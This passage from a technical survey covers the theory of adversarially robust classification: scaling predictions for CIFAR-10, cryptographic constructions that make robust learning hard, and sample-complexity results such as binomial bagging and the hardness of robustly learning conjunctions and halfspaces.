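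The fitted formulas predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the 73.71% network used, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This prediction deserves some suspicion because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes one family of networks and one training method. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also finds diminishing returns from each doubling of the training set when it measures certified accuracy, which counts only the inputs that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change. Bartoldson and colleagues took the form of their equations from studies of language models, and their main text does not cite the Gaussian model.

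The team then asked what explains the constant E. The network with 73.71% accuracy had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and three team members tried to classify those pictures themselves. Assuming that people would classify all the others correctly, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Partly using GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the misclassified pictures invalid because they no longer matched their labels. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

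Only three people judged the pictures, all from the team itself, and the agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. Still, the problem is visible in the pictures. Measuring robust error against the original label assumes that no small change alters what a picture shows. That assumption is safe for a weak network, which nearly invisible changes can fool, but an attack on a strong network sometimes succeeds only by making the picture look like a different animal. One test picture is labeled "horse", and after the attack people no longer agree that it shows one. A classifier should not call that altered picture a horse, and no amount of training data will teach it to.

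## 2018 to 2019: tasks where robust learning is computationally hard

The list-searching learner of Bubeck and colleagues needs few examples but takes far too long to run. In 2018 and 2019, theorists built artificial tasks for which they argued that no efficient learner can find a robust classifier. Some of their arguments apply to a broad family of algorithms and need no assumptions, while others apply to every efficient algorithm but rely on cryptographic assumptions.

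### Five worlds

Degwekar and colleagues start from tasks that are easy to learn without an attacker and ask what can go wrong when there is one. They distinguish five "worlds", four of which match the explanations that Bubeck and colleagues listed in May 2018. The other, World 2, comes from *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which added a case that the group's first list had missed, in which a robust classifier exists and may even be known, but takes too long to run.

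| World | Robust classifier | Task that shows the world is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None exists | Pictures generated from Gaussian noise |
| 2 | Exists, but is too slow to run | Telling pseudorandom strings from random ones |
| 3 | Runs efficiently, but learning it takes too much data | The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues |
| 4 | Runs efficiently and needs little data, but takes too long to find | A hidden subspace; coded pseudorandom functions |
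| 5 | Runs efficiently, and an efficient learner exists | (Perhaps nobody has found the learner yet) |

The boundaries between categories are coarse. "Robust" here means correct on about 99% of inputs under every allowed change, so a task for which the best possible classifier reaches 80% doesn't fit neatly into any category.

The example for World 1 is a 2018 result by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. A generator turns a list of d random numbers, each from a standard bell curve, into a picture. No matter how a classifier divides the possible lists into two equally likely classes, at least 95% of them lie within distance 2 of the other class. The most robust division is a flat cut through the middle, and 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre. Treated as a vector, a typical list has length about √d, which is 100 for d = 10,000, so a change of 2% is usually enough to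 switch the answer. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, this change moves the picture by at most 2L.

Whether this applies to photographs depends on L. People recognise photographs with few errors and are hard to fool with small changes, so Bubeck and colleagues suspect that L would have to be very large for real images, in which case the theorem permits robust classifiers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) lists several similar theorems and notes that none yet covers images or voices, because nobody understands those distributions precisely enough.

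World 2 needs only a pseudorandom generator, say one that stretches 128 random bits into 256. Each example of class 0 is a 0 followed by an output of the generator. Each example of class 1 is a 1 followed by 256 random bits. Reading the first bit classifies everything correctly. But an attacker who may change a single bit can set the first bit to 0 in every example. The classes then differ only in whether the remaining string is pseudorandom, which by definition no efficient test can detect, so every efficient classifier is reduced to guessing. (The version that Bubeck and colleagues give for World 2 leaves out the first bit, which makes even ordinary classification infeasible.)

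With unlimited time, a classifier can do much better. It ignores the first bit and searches for a generator output that differs from the rest of the input in at most 12 places. It answers 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. When the attacker may change up to 12 bits, this classifier is always right for class 0. It is wrong for class 1 only if the original random string was within 24 changes of some output. There are at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, and fewer than 2¹¹⁵ strings lie within 24 changes of each, so fewer than 2²⁴³ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, or about one in 8,000, are that close to an output.

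World 5 is hard to demonstrate, but an experiment that Bubeck and colleagues discuss gives an idea of it. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. The networks had adversarial examples near most points. Yet a classifier that measures the distance from the centre is robust, and a simple learner can find it.

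### A hidden subspace

Bubeck and colleagues built the first task for World 4 by hiding a pattern in Gaussian noise. The pattern relies on moments. A distribution's first moment is the average of its values, the second is the average of their squares, the third is the average of their cubes, and so on. Two distributions can agree on many moments and still look quite different.

Suppose, for example, that a number in class 0 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, while a number in class 1 is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both classes have average 0, average square 1 and average cube 0, like a standard bell curve. They first differ at the fourth power, where the averages are 1 and 3. But anyone can tell which class a single number came from, because values from different classes are at least 0.73 apart. With ten possible values for one class and eleven for the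 other, the same method matches the first 19 moments (averages of powers). The values then lie closer together, with a gap of order 1/√m for m moments. The actual construction also blurs each value slightly, so that the numbers form narrow peaks.

To hide these numbers in d-dimensional space, Bubeck and colleagues pick k secret directions at right angles to one another. Along each of them, inputs in class 0 follow the first pattern and inputs in class 1 follow the second. In every other direction, both classes are plain Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the directions can classify an input by measuring it along each one and checking which pattern most of the measurements fit. An attacker has to push most of the k measurements across a gap to fool this classifier, which takes a total change of order √(k/m).

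Learning is much harder for a learner who doesn't know the directions. In high dimension, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to all the secret ones, and the data look like Gaussian noise along it. Averages, variances and correlations don't help, because both classes match Gaussian noise on every moment up to the m-th. So far, though, the task is hard even without an attacker. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add one more coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. This makes ordinary learning trivial, since a linear classifier can read the label from that coordinate, but an attacker who can move an input by more than ρ can erase the information in it. Later papers reused this trick, and the first bit in the generator task is an example.

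### What the statistical query bound covers

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the task is hard in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced. An SQ learner submits a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, works within this model because each step needs only an average gradient, and so do logistic regression and support vector machines. About T/τ² real examples are enough to answer T queries with precision τ, so about a million are enough for 100 queries at a precision of 0.01.

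For the hidden-subspace task, an SQ learner needs a number of queries that is exponential in a power of d. The proof uses an exponentially large family of possible subspaces, each nearly perpendicular to all the others. Any one query can distinguish the planted pattern from pure noise for only a tiny fraction of these subspaces, so the learner needs many queries. The bound holds even when τ is exponentially small, which is more precision than a polynomial number of examples could provide. It doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, and it applies even to learning a classifier that does only slightly better than guessing under attack. A learner with unlimited time needs only order d examples.

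The bound does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues couldn't prove that this method fails on their task, but they expected it to, because an input's distances to the two classes also agree on many moments. The bound also doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, a method for solving linear equations. It solves some problems over finite fields that are exponentially hard for SQ learners, and in 2018 Bubeck and colleagues knew of no other such exceptions. Their task uses real numbers, so they thought a fast algorithm for it would be a major surprise. The bound is good evidence that the task is hard, especially for the way people train networks, but it isn't a proof.

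The robust classifier also tolerates only small changes, of size a little below √(log d), while the inputs have length about √d. For d = 10,000, these sizes are about 3 and 100, ignoring constants.

### A generator with a trapdoor

Six months later, in the second paper, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the SQ model with a standard cryptographic assumption. They returned to the generator task, where class 0 is a 0 followed by a pseudorandom string and class 1 is a 1 followed by a random string. With an ordinary generator, this task belongs to World 2. Moving it to World 4 requires a generator whose pseudorandom strings can be recognised efficiently using a secret that the learner can't find.

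They used a generator that Blum, Blum and Shub published in 1986. It starts with a random number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N. Here N is the product of two primes, p and q, that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the version Degwekar and colleagues describe, the generator outputs the last binary digit of every number in the sequence except the final one, which it outputs in full.

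With p = 3, q = 11 and a start at 5, the sequence is 25, 31, 4, 16. The first three numbers are odd, odd and even, so the output is 1, 1, 0, followed by 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can run the sequence backwards. Modulo 33, 16 has four square roots (4, 7, 26 and 29), but only 4 is itself a square. In the same way, 4 leads back to 31, and 31 to 25. Since 25, 31 and 4 are odd, odd and even, they match the output, so the string came from the generator. A random string passes this test only if its final number is a square, which has a probability of about 1/4, and its three bits match. The chance of both is about 1 in 32 here and practically zero for longer strings.

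Without p and q, going backwards seems infeasible when N is large. Bubeck and colleagues rely on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says that no efficient algorithm can recognise squares modulo N without knowing the factors. A fast factoring algorithm would refute it. If the assumption holds, no efficient learner can do better than guessing once the attacker has set the first bit to 0. The obstacle is computing time rather than lack of data, because a learner with unlimited time could identify the factors from a number of examples proportional to the length of N.

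The paper also claimed that the task has an efficient classifier that is "maximally robust", meaning that it tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this claim. The classifier from the counting argument for World 2 tolerates many flipped bits but is far too slow to be practical, while the fast classifier that uses the trapdoor needs the final number intact. If the attacker changes 16 to 17 in the toy example, the key holder no longer has the correct number to run backwards from.

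The key holder can try to undo the attacker's changes by testing every string within c flips of the input. For a string of 10,000 bits, there are 10,000 candidates with one flip, about 50 million with two, and about 3 × 10³³ with ten. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed c, but not if c grows with the length of the string, so the efficient robust classifier is known to handle only a constant number of flipped bits. Degwekar and colleagues traced the difficulty of doing better to an open problem in computational number theory. It is unclear whether the factors help at all if an attacker deletes the final number.

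### Correcting an eighth of the bits

Error-correcting codes solve this problem. A code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it after some bits have changed. A simple code repeats each bit three times, so 101 becomes 111000111, and a majority vote in each triple undoes a single flip. An attacker can defeat it by flipping two bits of the same triple. Better codes spread each bit of the message over the whole encoded message, called the codeword. Degwekar and colleagues use a code whose codeword length m is proportional to the message length. Its efficient decoder corrects up to m/8 flips, wherever the attacker puts them.

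They also replace the generator with a pseudorandom function, F_k, which turns a string x into a single bit with the help of a secret key k. An efficient algorithm without the key may ask for the value at as many strings as it has time for, and still can't tell F_k from a table that somebody filled in by tossing coins. Such functions exist whenever one-way functions do. The task is then

class 0: 0, followed by Encode(x, F_k(x))

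class 1: 1, followed by Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)),

where x is random. If x is 1011 and F_k(x) = 1, for instance, then class 0 encodes the message 10111 and class 1 encodes 10110.

Anyone who knows k can classify robustly and quickly by ignoring the first bit, decoding the rest, computing F_k(x), and comparing it with the last bit of the message. A learner can also decode, because the code is public, and can work out F_k(x) for every x in its labelled examples. But a new example almost certainly contains a new x. Once the attacker has set the first bit to 0, classifying that example means predicting F_k(x), which no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance. One flipped bit is therefore enough to defeat any classifier an efficient learner can produce, whereas the classifier that uses k withstands 1,000 flips if the codeword has 8,000 bits.

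This improves on the trapdoor generator in two ways. First, the tolerance is now a constant fraction of the input. Degwekar and colleagues note that other codes raise it to nearly a quarter, and they sketch a variant that would reach nearly half. Second, the construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, rather than that recognising squares modulo N is hard. If someone found a fast factoring algorithm, the task could still be built from a different one-way function.

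Replacing F_k with a truly random function g, whose value at each x is a coin toss, moves the task to World 2. No short key describes g, and nearly every such function is too complicated for any efficient program to compute, or even to guess noticeably better than chance. A slow classifier can still decode the message and look up g(x), so a robust classifier exists, but no efficient one does. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, but nobody can generate its examples efficiently either. Degwekar and colleagues give a second version whose examples can be generated efficiently, but it needs a one-way function.

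### Are the hard tasks contrived?

All these tasks attach an easy label to something incomprehensible. Photographs do not seem to work like that, so one can object that a theorem about encrypted labels does not apply to them. Bubeck and colleagues had already said that the most important open question for their thesis was whether robust learning is hard for natural distributions. They considered the question difficult because there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is. Garg and colleagues considered a similar objection to a task of their own, in which the attacker, not the learner, faces the hard computation. They replied that before their work nobody had proved that hardness could help a defender in even one case.

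The same kind of modest reply works here. One example is enough to show that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that one can be learned efficiently. Any proof that robust image recognition is feasible must therefore use some property of images that these tasks lack.

The easy label may also be less artificial than it looks. Ilyas and colleagues hypothesized in 2019 that real data contain features that predict the label well but that small perturbations can destroy. The extra coordinate in the hidden-subspace task is an extreme example of such a feature.

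Degwekar and colleagues concede that the difficulty in their coded task comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations, so they built another task that needs no added label. It is based on learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem related to LWE that uses bits.

In this task, class 0 consists of the strings that satisfy a list of parity checks, each requiring that certain bits have an even sum. Class 1 consists of the same strings with every bit flipped. Given enough examples of, say, 28,800-bit strings, a learner can use Gaussian elimination to find all the checks that hold, then classify new strings perfectly and generate more of them. But a typical check found this way involves about half of the bits, so a few random flips make its result useless.

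These checks include 3,600 hidden ones that involve only 19 bits each. No bit appears in more than 19 of them, so an attacker who flips up to 60 bits can change the results of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140. A class 0 input therefore fails at most 1,140 hidden checks after the attack. A class 1 input has all its bits flipped, which breaks every hidden check because 19 is odd, so it still fails at least 2,460 after the attack. Anyone who knows the hidden checks can tell the classes apart by counting failures. Under the LPN assumption, classification is infeasible without knowing those checks, even if the attacker only flips 19 bits at random.

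Cryptographers were studying this problem long before adversarial examples, so Degwekar and colleagues call it more natural, though they admit the notion is subjective. In this task, an efficient learner can model the clean data completely, well enough to generate new examples, and still fail under attack. If the flips affect a constant fraction of the bits, the hidden checks also stop working. Under a stronger version of the assumption, a closely related task then has no efficient robust classifier, so it belongs to World 2.

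However, the attack in the LPN task is random noise, and image classifiers usually withstand random noise that is as small as an attacker's changes. The task shows that perturbations can make an easy problem hard, but it doesn't reproduce the phenomenon that started the field, which was that classifiers fail on small, deliberately chosen changes.

### The win-win theorem

Another reply to the objection is that the cryptography is unavoidable, because Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn yields a one-way function. Their proof assumes that the robust classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs in each class, whatever allowed change the attacker makes, and that there is one efficient attacker against which no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60% of the time. It also assumes that examples can be generated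 efficiently, which excludes the coin-toss function g.

The proof compares two distributions, the attacked examples of class 0 and the attacked examples of class 1. The robust classifier tells them apart, so they are statistically far apart. No efficient test can distinguish them, because such a test would itself be an efficient classifier that withstands the attack. Cryptographers already knew how to make a one-way function from two distributions like these. Roughly, the function takes a bit b and the coin tosses needed to generate and attack an example, and outputs an attacked example of class b. It is easy to compute, but anyone who could invert it would recover b and so classify the attacked example.

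Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either robust classifiers are efficiently learnable or cryptographers gain a new source of one-way functions. Cryptographers would also gain a weak form of public-key encryption if the sender, Bob, can produce fresh examples and the receiver, Alice, can create the task together with its robust classifier. To send the bit b, Bob takes a fresh example of class b and applies the attack. Alice decrypts the result with the robust classifier, which serves as her secret key. A naturally occurring task might meet neither condition, but the LPN task meets both, and the proof that robust learning is hard there is the same as the security proof of a known encryption scheme.

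### Does the theorem make photographs look easier?

From this, Degwekar and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion about natural tasks. People seem to classify photographs robustly, so robust classifiers presumably exist. If they were infeasible to learn, slightly altered pictures of cats and dogs would be a kind of ciphertext that anyone can read at a glance but no efficiently trained program can. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying ordinary images gave rise to one-way functions, let alone public-key encryption. They therefore suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently and that we just haven't discovered the right algorithm.

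This argument is part theorem and part judgment about what would be surprising. The theorem also does not cover moderate shortages of data. A learner that needs √d times as many examples still counts as efficient under the theorem's definition, so even if the optimistic reading is right, photographs could belong to either World 3 or World 5.

A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that its definition of hardness requires the attacker to be constructive, meaning that it finds the bad perturbations in a reasonable time, and universal, meaning that the same attacker defeats every efficient learner. The first requirement is sensible, since perturbations that nobody can find do little harm. Universality makes the hard tasks more impressive, because in all of them one simple attack, such as setting the first bit to 0, works against every such learner. But it weakens the converse,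 which applies only to tasks that have such an attack.

Attacks on real classifiers usually aren't designed to fool every classifier, since the standard gradient attack tailors each perturbation to one network. If every image classifier anyone can train had its own adversarial examples, but no single procedure produced perturbations that fooled them all, robust learning would be infeasible in the sense that matters to a user. The theorem would still not yield a one-way function, so there would be no surprising consequence to argue from. Degwekar and colleagues say they don't know whether hardness against tailored attacks implies any cryptography.

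They did consider a way to turn tailored attacks into a universal one. By an argument from game theory, if every classifier has a successful attacker, then for each time limit T a single attacker defeats all classifiers that run within time T. But this attacker may need much longer than T, say T². A one-way function must resist inversion even by someone who spends far more time than it took to compute, whereas these attacked examples may take longer to generate than the classifiers they fool are allowed to run.

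Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, made the trade-off more exact in a related setting. They prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, every classification task learnable within suitable limits has either a single attack that fools every smaller defender or a single defence that withstands every smaller attacker. Their attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly changed one, and their defender may flag inputs as suspicious, so the result doesn't settle the question for small perturbations. The attacker also still has more resources than the defenders it fools, whereas a one-way function requires the reverse.

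Image attacks tend to transfer between networks, which is some reason to think the universal definition isn't hopelessly far from practice. But measured accuracy suggests that CIFAR-10 does not meet the definition. The theorem requires a task on which every efficiently learned classifier does little better than guess under attack. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, and the best network described earlier kept 73.7% against a strong set of tailored attacks. The all-or-nothing hardness of the tasks in this section therefore does not explain the gap between that network and human performance. A milder kind of hardness still might. If the coded task were mixed with an easy one, so that three quarters of the inputs were easy to classify robustly and the rest infeasible, an efficient learner would stop partway between guessing and perfect accuracy.

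## 2019 to 2026: which classes of classifiers can be learned robustly

Theorists designed the tasks described so far to make robust learning hard. Learning theorists usually ask more generally whether some learner can do nearly as well as the best classifier in a given class on every distribution. For ordinary error, such a learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, and it can simply output the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked whether the same is true of robust error.

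The obvious way to learn a robust classifier is robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which outputs the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, counting (x, y) as a mistake if the classifier is wrong anywhere in B(x). Adversarial training approximates robust ERM, using gradient steps instead of an exact search. Bubeck and colleagues' learner applies robust ERM to a finite list of classifiers, where it works well. Montasser and colleagues showed that it can fail completely for infinite classes, even when the VC dimension is 1.

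### A class that no proper learner can learn

The example uses 300 points whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Every classifier in the class answers +1 almost everywhere, including at the 300 points. For each way of choosing 100 of these points, the class has one classifier that is fragile at exactly those 100, because it answers −1 at a single spot inside each one's perturbation set. No two classifiers share such a spot.

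The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because no two of its classifiers output −1 on the same input. Labeling two inputs in every possible way would require two classifiers that output −1 on the first input: one that also outputs −1 on the second, and one that doesn't.

Now suppose that all examples are drawn uniformly from 200 of the 300 points, always with the label +1. The classifier that is fragile at the other 100 points has a robust error of zero. The learner receives 100 examples, so at least 200 of the 300 points are missing from its sample, and 100 of the missing points never occur. A proper learner must output a classifier that is fragile at 100 points. It can avoid the points in its sample, but it can't tell which of the missing points will occur. On average, at least half of its fragile points are among those that do, so its average robust error is at least 50 out of 200,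 or 25%.

Montasser and colleagues prove that for every sample size there is a class of VC dimension 1 on which any proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine the classes for all sample sizes into a single class, also of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any finite number of examples.

In this example, robust ERM makes no mistakes on the training set, even under attack, but fails on a quarter of new inputs. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network failed in a similar way, though the cause may be different, because nobody has shown that neural networks resemble this contrived class. Still, the construction refutes the assumption that fitting enough data robustly guarantees robustness on new data.

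### Learning by majority vote

The classifier that answers +1 everywhere would be perfect here, but it isn't in the class. An improper learner can still produce it by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class. No two classifiers share a hidden spot, so at most one of the three is wrong at any given place, and the majority answers +1 everywhere. The improper learner therefore succeeds where a proper learner fails even with unlimited data and computing power, whereas in Pitt and Valiant's example it only saved computing time.

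Montasser and colleagues generalized voting to every class of finite VC dimension and all perturbation sets. Their learner adds every allowed perturbation of every training example to the training set, then merges perturbations that the relevant classifiers can't distinguish, which leaves a finite set. It then applies boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence, each time giving more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. After enough rounds, for each perturbation in the set, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right, so their majority vote makes no robust mistakes on the training data.

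They prove that the vote also works on new inputs by showing that a small part of the sample is enough to reconstruct it. A rule built from a few hundred examples is unlikely to handle ten thousand others correctly by luck.

The size of that part determines how much data the learner needs. This size is of order d·d\*, where d is the VC dimension and d\* is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of classifiers that can give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For linear classifiers, d\* is about as large as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, that is 2,047, so the bound is roughly 2,000 times the number of examples needed for ordinary learning.

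### Binomial bagging

It remained open until 2026 whether robust learning really needs exponentially many examples for some classes. Two papers then showed that it doesn't. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, published slightly earlier, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved it independently. If some classifier in the class has a robust error of zero, then order

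(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough to reach a robust error of ε with probability 1 − δ, whatever the perturbation sets. Ordinary learning already needs this many examples in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover the agnostic setting, where even the best classifier in the class makes some mistakes. To come within ε of the best robust error, the learner needs order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again as in ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for this setting is larger by logarithmic factors. Both papers use improper learners, so their results are consistent with the 2019 result about proper learners.

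Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. It runs robust ERM on every subset of the training sample, where each subset corresponds to one outcome of tossing a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. A sample of m examples therefore gives 2^m classifiers, which classify an input by majority vote.

The proof uses a leave-one-out test, which sets aside one of the m examples, runs binomial bagging on the rest, and lets the attacker alter the example set aside. The test is repeated for every example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the attacker succeeds at most 60d times, however large m is, as long as some classifier in the class makes no robust mistakes on the sample. A new example is statistically no different from one set aside, so the expected robust error is at most about 60d/m. For d = 1 and 12,000 examples, this bound is about 0.5%.

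To see why, suppose that d = 1 and the attacker succeeds on 60 examples. For each example, choose one altered input that the vote misclassifies.

The first counting step shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. For each failed example, the vote was among the classifiers from the half of all subsets that leave it out. Since the vote was wrong, at least half of those classifiers, and so at least a quarter of all the classifiers, were wrong on the altered input. This holds for each of the 60 altered inputs, so on average a subset's classifier is wrong on at least 15 of them. No classifier can be wrong on more than 60, so at least one subset in 16 must have a classifier that is wrong on 12 or more, or the average would be below 15.

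The second step shows that this is impossible. There are 2⁶⁰ possible patterns of right and wrong answers on the 60 altered inputs, but by Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension 1 can produce at most 61 of them. So at least one pattern with 12 or more errors comes from at least one in 16 × 61 = 976 of all subsets. Robust ERM is never wrong on an altered version of an example it trained on, so every subset that produces this pattern must leave out the same 12 or more examples. At most one subset in 2¹² = 4,096 does so, which contradicts the lower bound of one in 976.

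The same argument works for larger d. The number of patterns grows only polynomially in q, while the share of subsets that leave out a given set of q/5 examples shrinks exponentially, which leads to a contradiction once q exceeds 60d.

The proof also shows how voting avoids the failure of robust ERM. In the class with hidden spots, each classifier is fragile near many inputs, but only a few classifiers are wrong on any particular altered input. To fool the vote, an attacker needs one altered input on which at least half of the classifiers are wrong, whereas a hidden spot is enough to fool a single classifier.

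The leave-one-out bound holds on average over samples. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run binomial bagging on many initial segments of the sample, starting with the first quarter, and take a majority vote over the results. In the agnostic setting, they also use extra examples to choose the share of votes needed for a "yes", instead of fixing it at one half.

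### Why the Gaussian gap remains

These theorems are consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, who proved that robust learning in the Gaussian model takes many more examples than ordinary learning. The theorems compare the two kinds of learning on the worst distribution for a class, whereas the Gaussian model is a single, unusually easy distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin on inputs with d coordinates have VC dimension d, so in the worst case learning them takes on the order of d examples even without an attacker. For d = 10⁸ and a fixed target accuracy, the numbers of examples, ignoring constants, are as follows.

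| Distribution | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model, changes up to 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Worst distribution | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |

Robust learning can therefore require many examples on a distribution where ordinary learning requires few. Photographs may well have such a distribution, since networks learn to recognise them from far fewer examples than worst-case bounds require. The VC dimension of a large network is typically at least of the order of its number of parameters, which runs to millions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. With so few pictures, the 2026 bounds give no guarantee about either ordinary or robust error. They rule out a general law that robustness needs more data, but they can't be used to work out how many pictures a robust image classifier needs.

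### What binomial bagging costs to run

Nobody could run binomial bagging exactly as described, because a sample of 300 examples has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. But a random selection of subsets gives nearly the same vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that order d\* + log(m/δ) runs of robust ERM are enough for each initial segment of the sample, and Montasser's version needs only order d\* + log(1/δ) runs in total. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. The 2019 learner needed about m^d runs, and boosting rounds have to run one after another.

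However, d\* can be exponential in d, and Montasser proves that a learner sometimes needs that many calls to robust ERM. For every d, he constructs classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner has no other access to such a class and makes fewer than d\* calls, its robust error can exceed 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the optimal sample size. So for the worst classes, the exponential dependence on d has moved from the number of examples to the amount of computation. This does not happen for linear classifiers, whose d\* is about d.

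Each run must also solve robust ERM exactly, and no known method does this efficiently for neural networks. Adversarial training only approximates a solution, and it still takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained networks generalises better than a single one, but they report no experiments.

In theory, the vote could need much less data. If every perturbation set has at most k members, a single run of robust ERM needs order d·log k examples for a fixed accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, while the vote needs order d. In CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture can take up to 17 values, so log k is about 8,700. For some artificial classes, every proper learner needs more examples by a factor of order log k, but it isn't clear that this holds for networks.

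### Conjunctions and the number of flipped bits

Robust learning looks much harder when robust error is measured against the true label of the altered input instead of the original input's label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) used this definition in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* to study monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 are all 1" and form one of the simplest classes in learning theory. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and the attacker may flip up to ρ bits in each.

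Suppose n = 100, and consider two rules, each a conjunction of 40 bits, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, so in a sample of a million examples every label is almost certainly "no", whichever rule is true. But at least half of all strings have 20 or more of the second rule's 40 bits set to 1. The attacker can make any of these strings satisfy the second rule by flipping at most 20 bits, none of which belong to the first rule. The two rules now give different answers, and the learner has no evidence about which is right. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its robust error averages about 25% or more over the two possibilities.

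This argument works whenever ρ grows faster than log n. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a polynomial number of examples is enough if ρ is at most of order log n. A short conjunction is true often enough for the learner to identify it exactly, while a long one remains false on nearly all inputs even after the attack. The result holds for any distribution in which strings that differ in one bit have similar probabilities. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) later showed that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with ρ for conjunctions and every class that contains them, including linear classifiers.

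These results don't conflict with the 2026 theorems, which use the original input's label. Under that definition, the rule "always answer no" is almost perfect in the example with 40-bit conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues' definition requires the learner to correctly label altered inputs that almost never appear in the data. This is impossible for any interesting class without assumptions about the data distribution, even if the attacker flips only one bit. For instance, if the first two bits are always equal in the data, no sample can be used to determine whether the label copies the first bit or the second.

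The impossibility result for conjunctions applies only when the attacker can change the correct label, because otherwise the two definitions agree. It also depends on the learner receiving only random examples. A learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels can start with a string of 100 ones, switch off one bit at a time, and identify any monotone conjunction after 100 questions.

Gourdeau and colleagues also gave a simpler proof that robust learning can be computationally hard, which holds under both definitions. They take any hard learning problem, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label, as Bubeck and colleagues did in the hidden-subspace task. A learner that must withstand k flipped bits then has to solve the original problem. The proof requires only that some hard learning problem exists, which is probably a weaker assumption than the existence of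 one-way functions.

### Halfspaces with imperfect labels

Linear classifiers are also called halfspaces because each labels the inputs on one side of a flat boundary "yes". An attacker who can move an input by up to a distance γ succeeds exactly when the input is already on the wrong side or lies within γ of the boundary. Robust learning of halfspaces is therefore the same as learning with a margin, which researchers had studied for decades. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) point out in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that earlier work had shown this needs essentially no more examples than ordinary agnostic learning, so the open questions were about computing time.

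When some halfspace has zero robust error, polynomial-time algorithms can find one with low robust error for many kinds of perturbation, including ℓ∞ changes. In the agnostic setting, which doesn't assume such a halfspace exists, matching the best halfspace is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax the goal. Their learner's halfspace only has to withstand perturbations up to, say, 90% of the attacker's maximum size, and its robust error may be 10% larger than the best halfspace's.

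Their algorithm uses an online learner, which adjusts its halfspace each time it makes a mistake. If all labels fit some halfspace with margin γ, this learner makes at most M mistakes before it succeeds. The algorithm repeatedly gives it a random training example that the current halfspace gets wrong. Some of these examples have misleading labels, but if the current halfspace makes at least 10% more mistakes than the best one, then the best halfspace correctly classifies at least one in eleven of the examples that the current one gets wrong. The chance that every pick in a run is such an example is therefore exponentially small in M but not zero, and the algorithm repeats the procedure enough times to make such a run likely.

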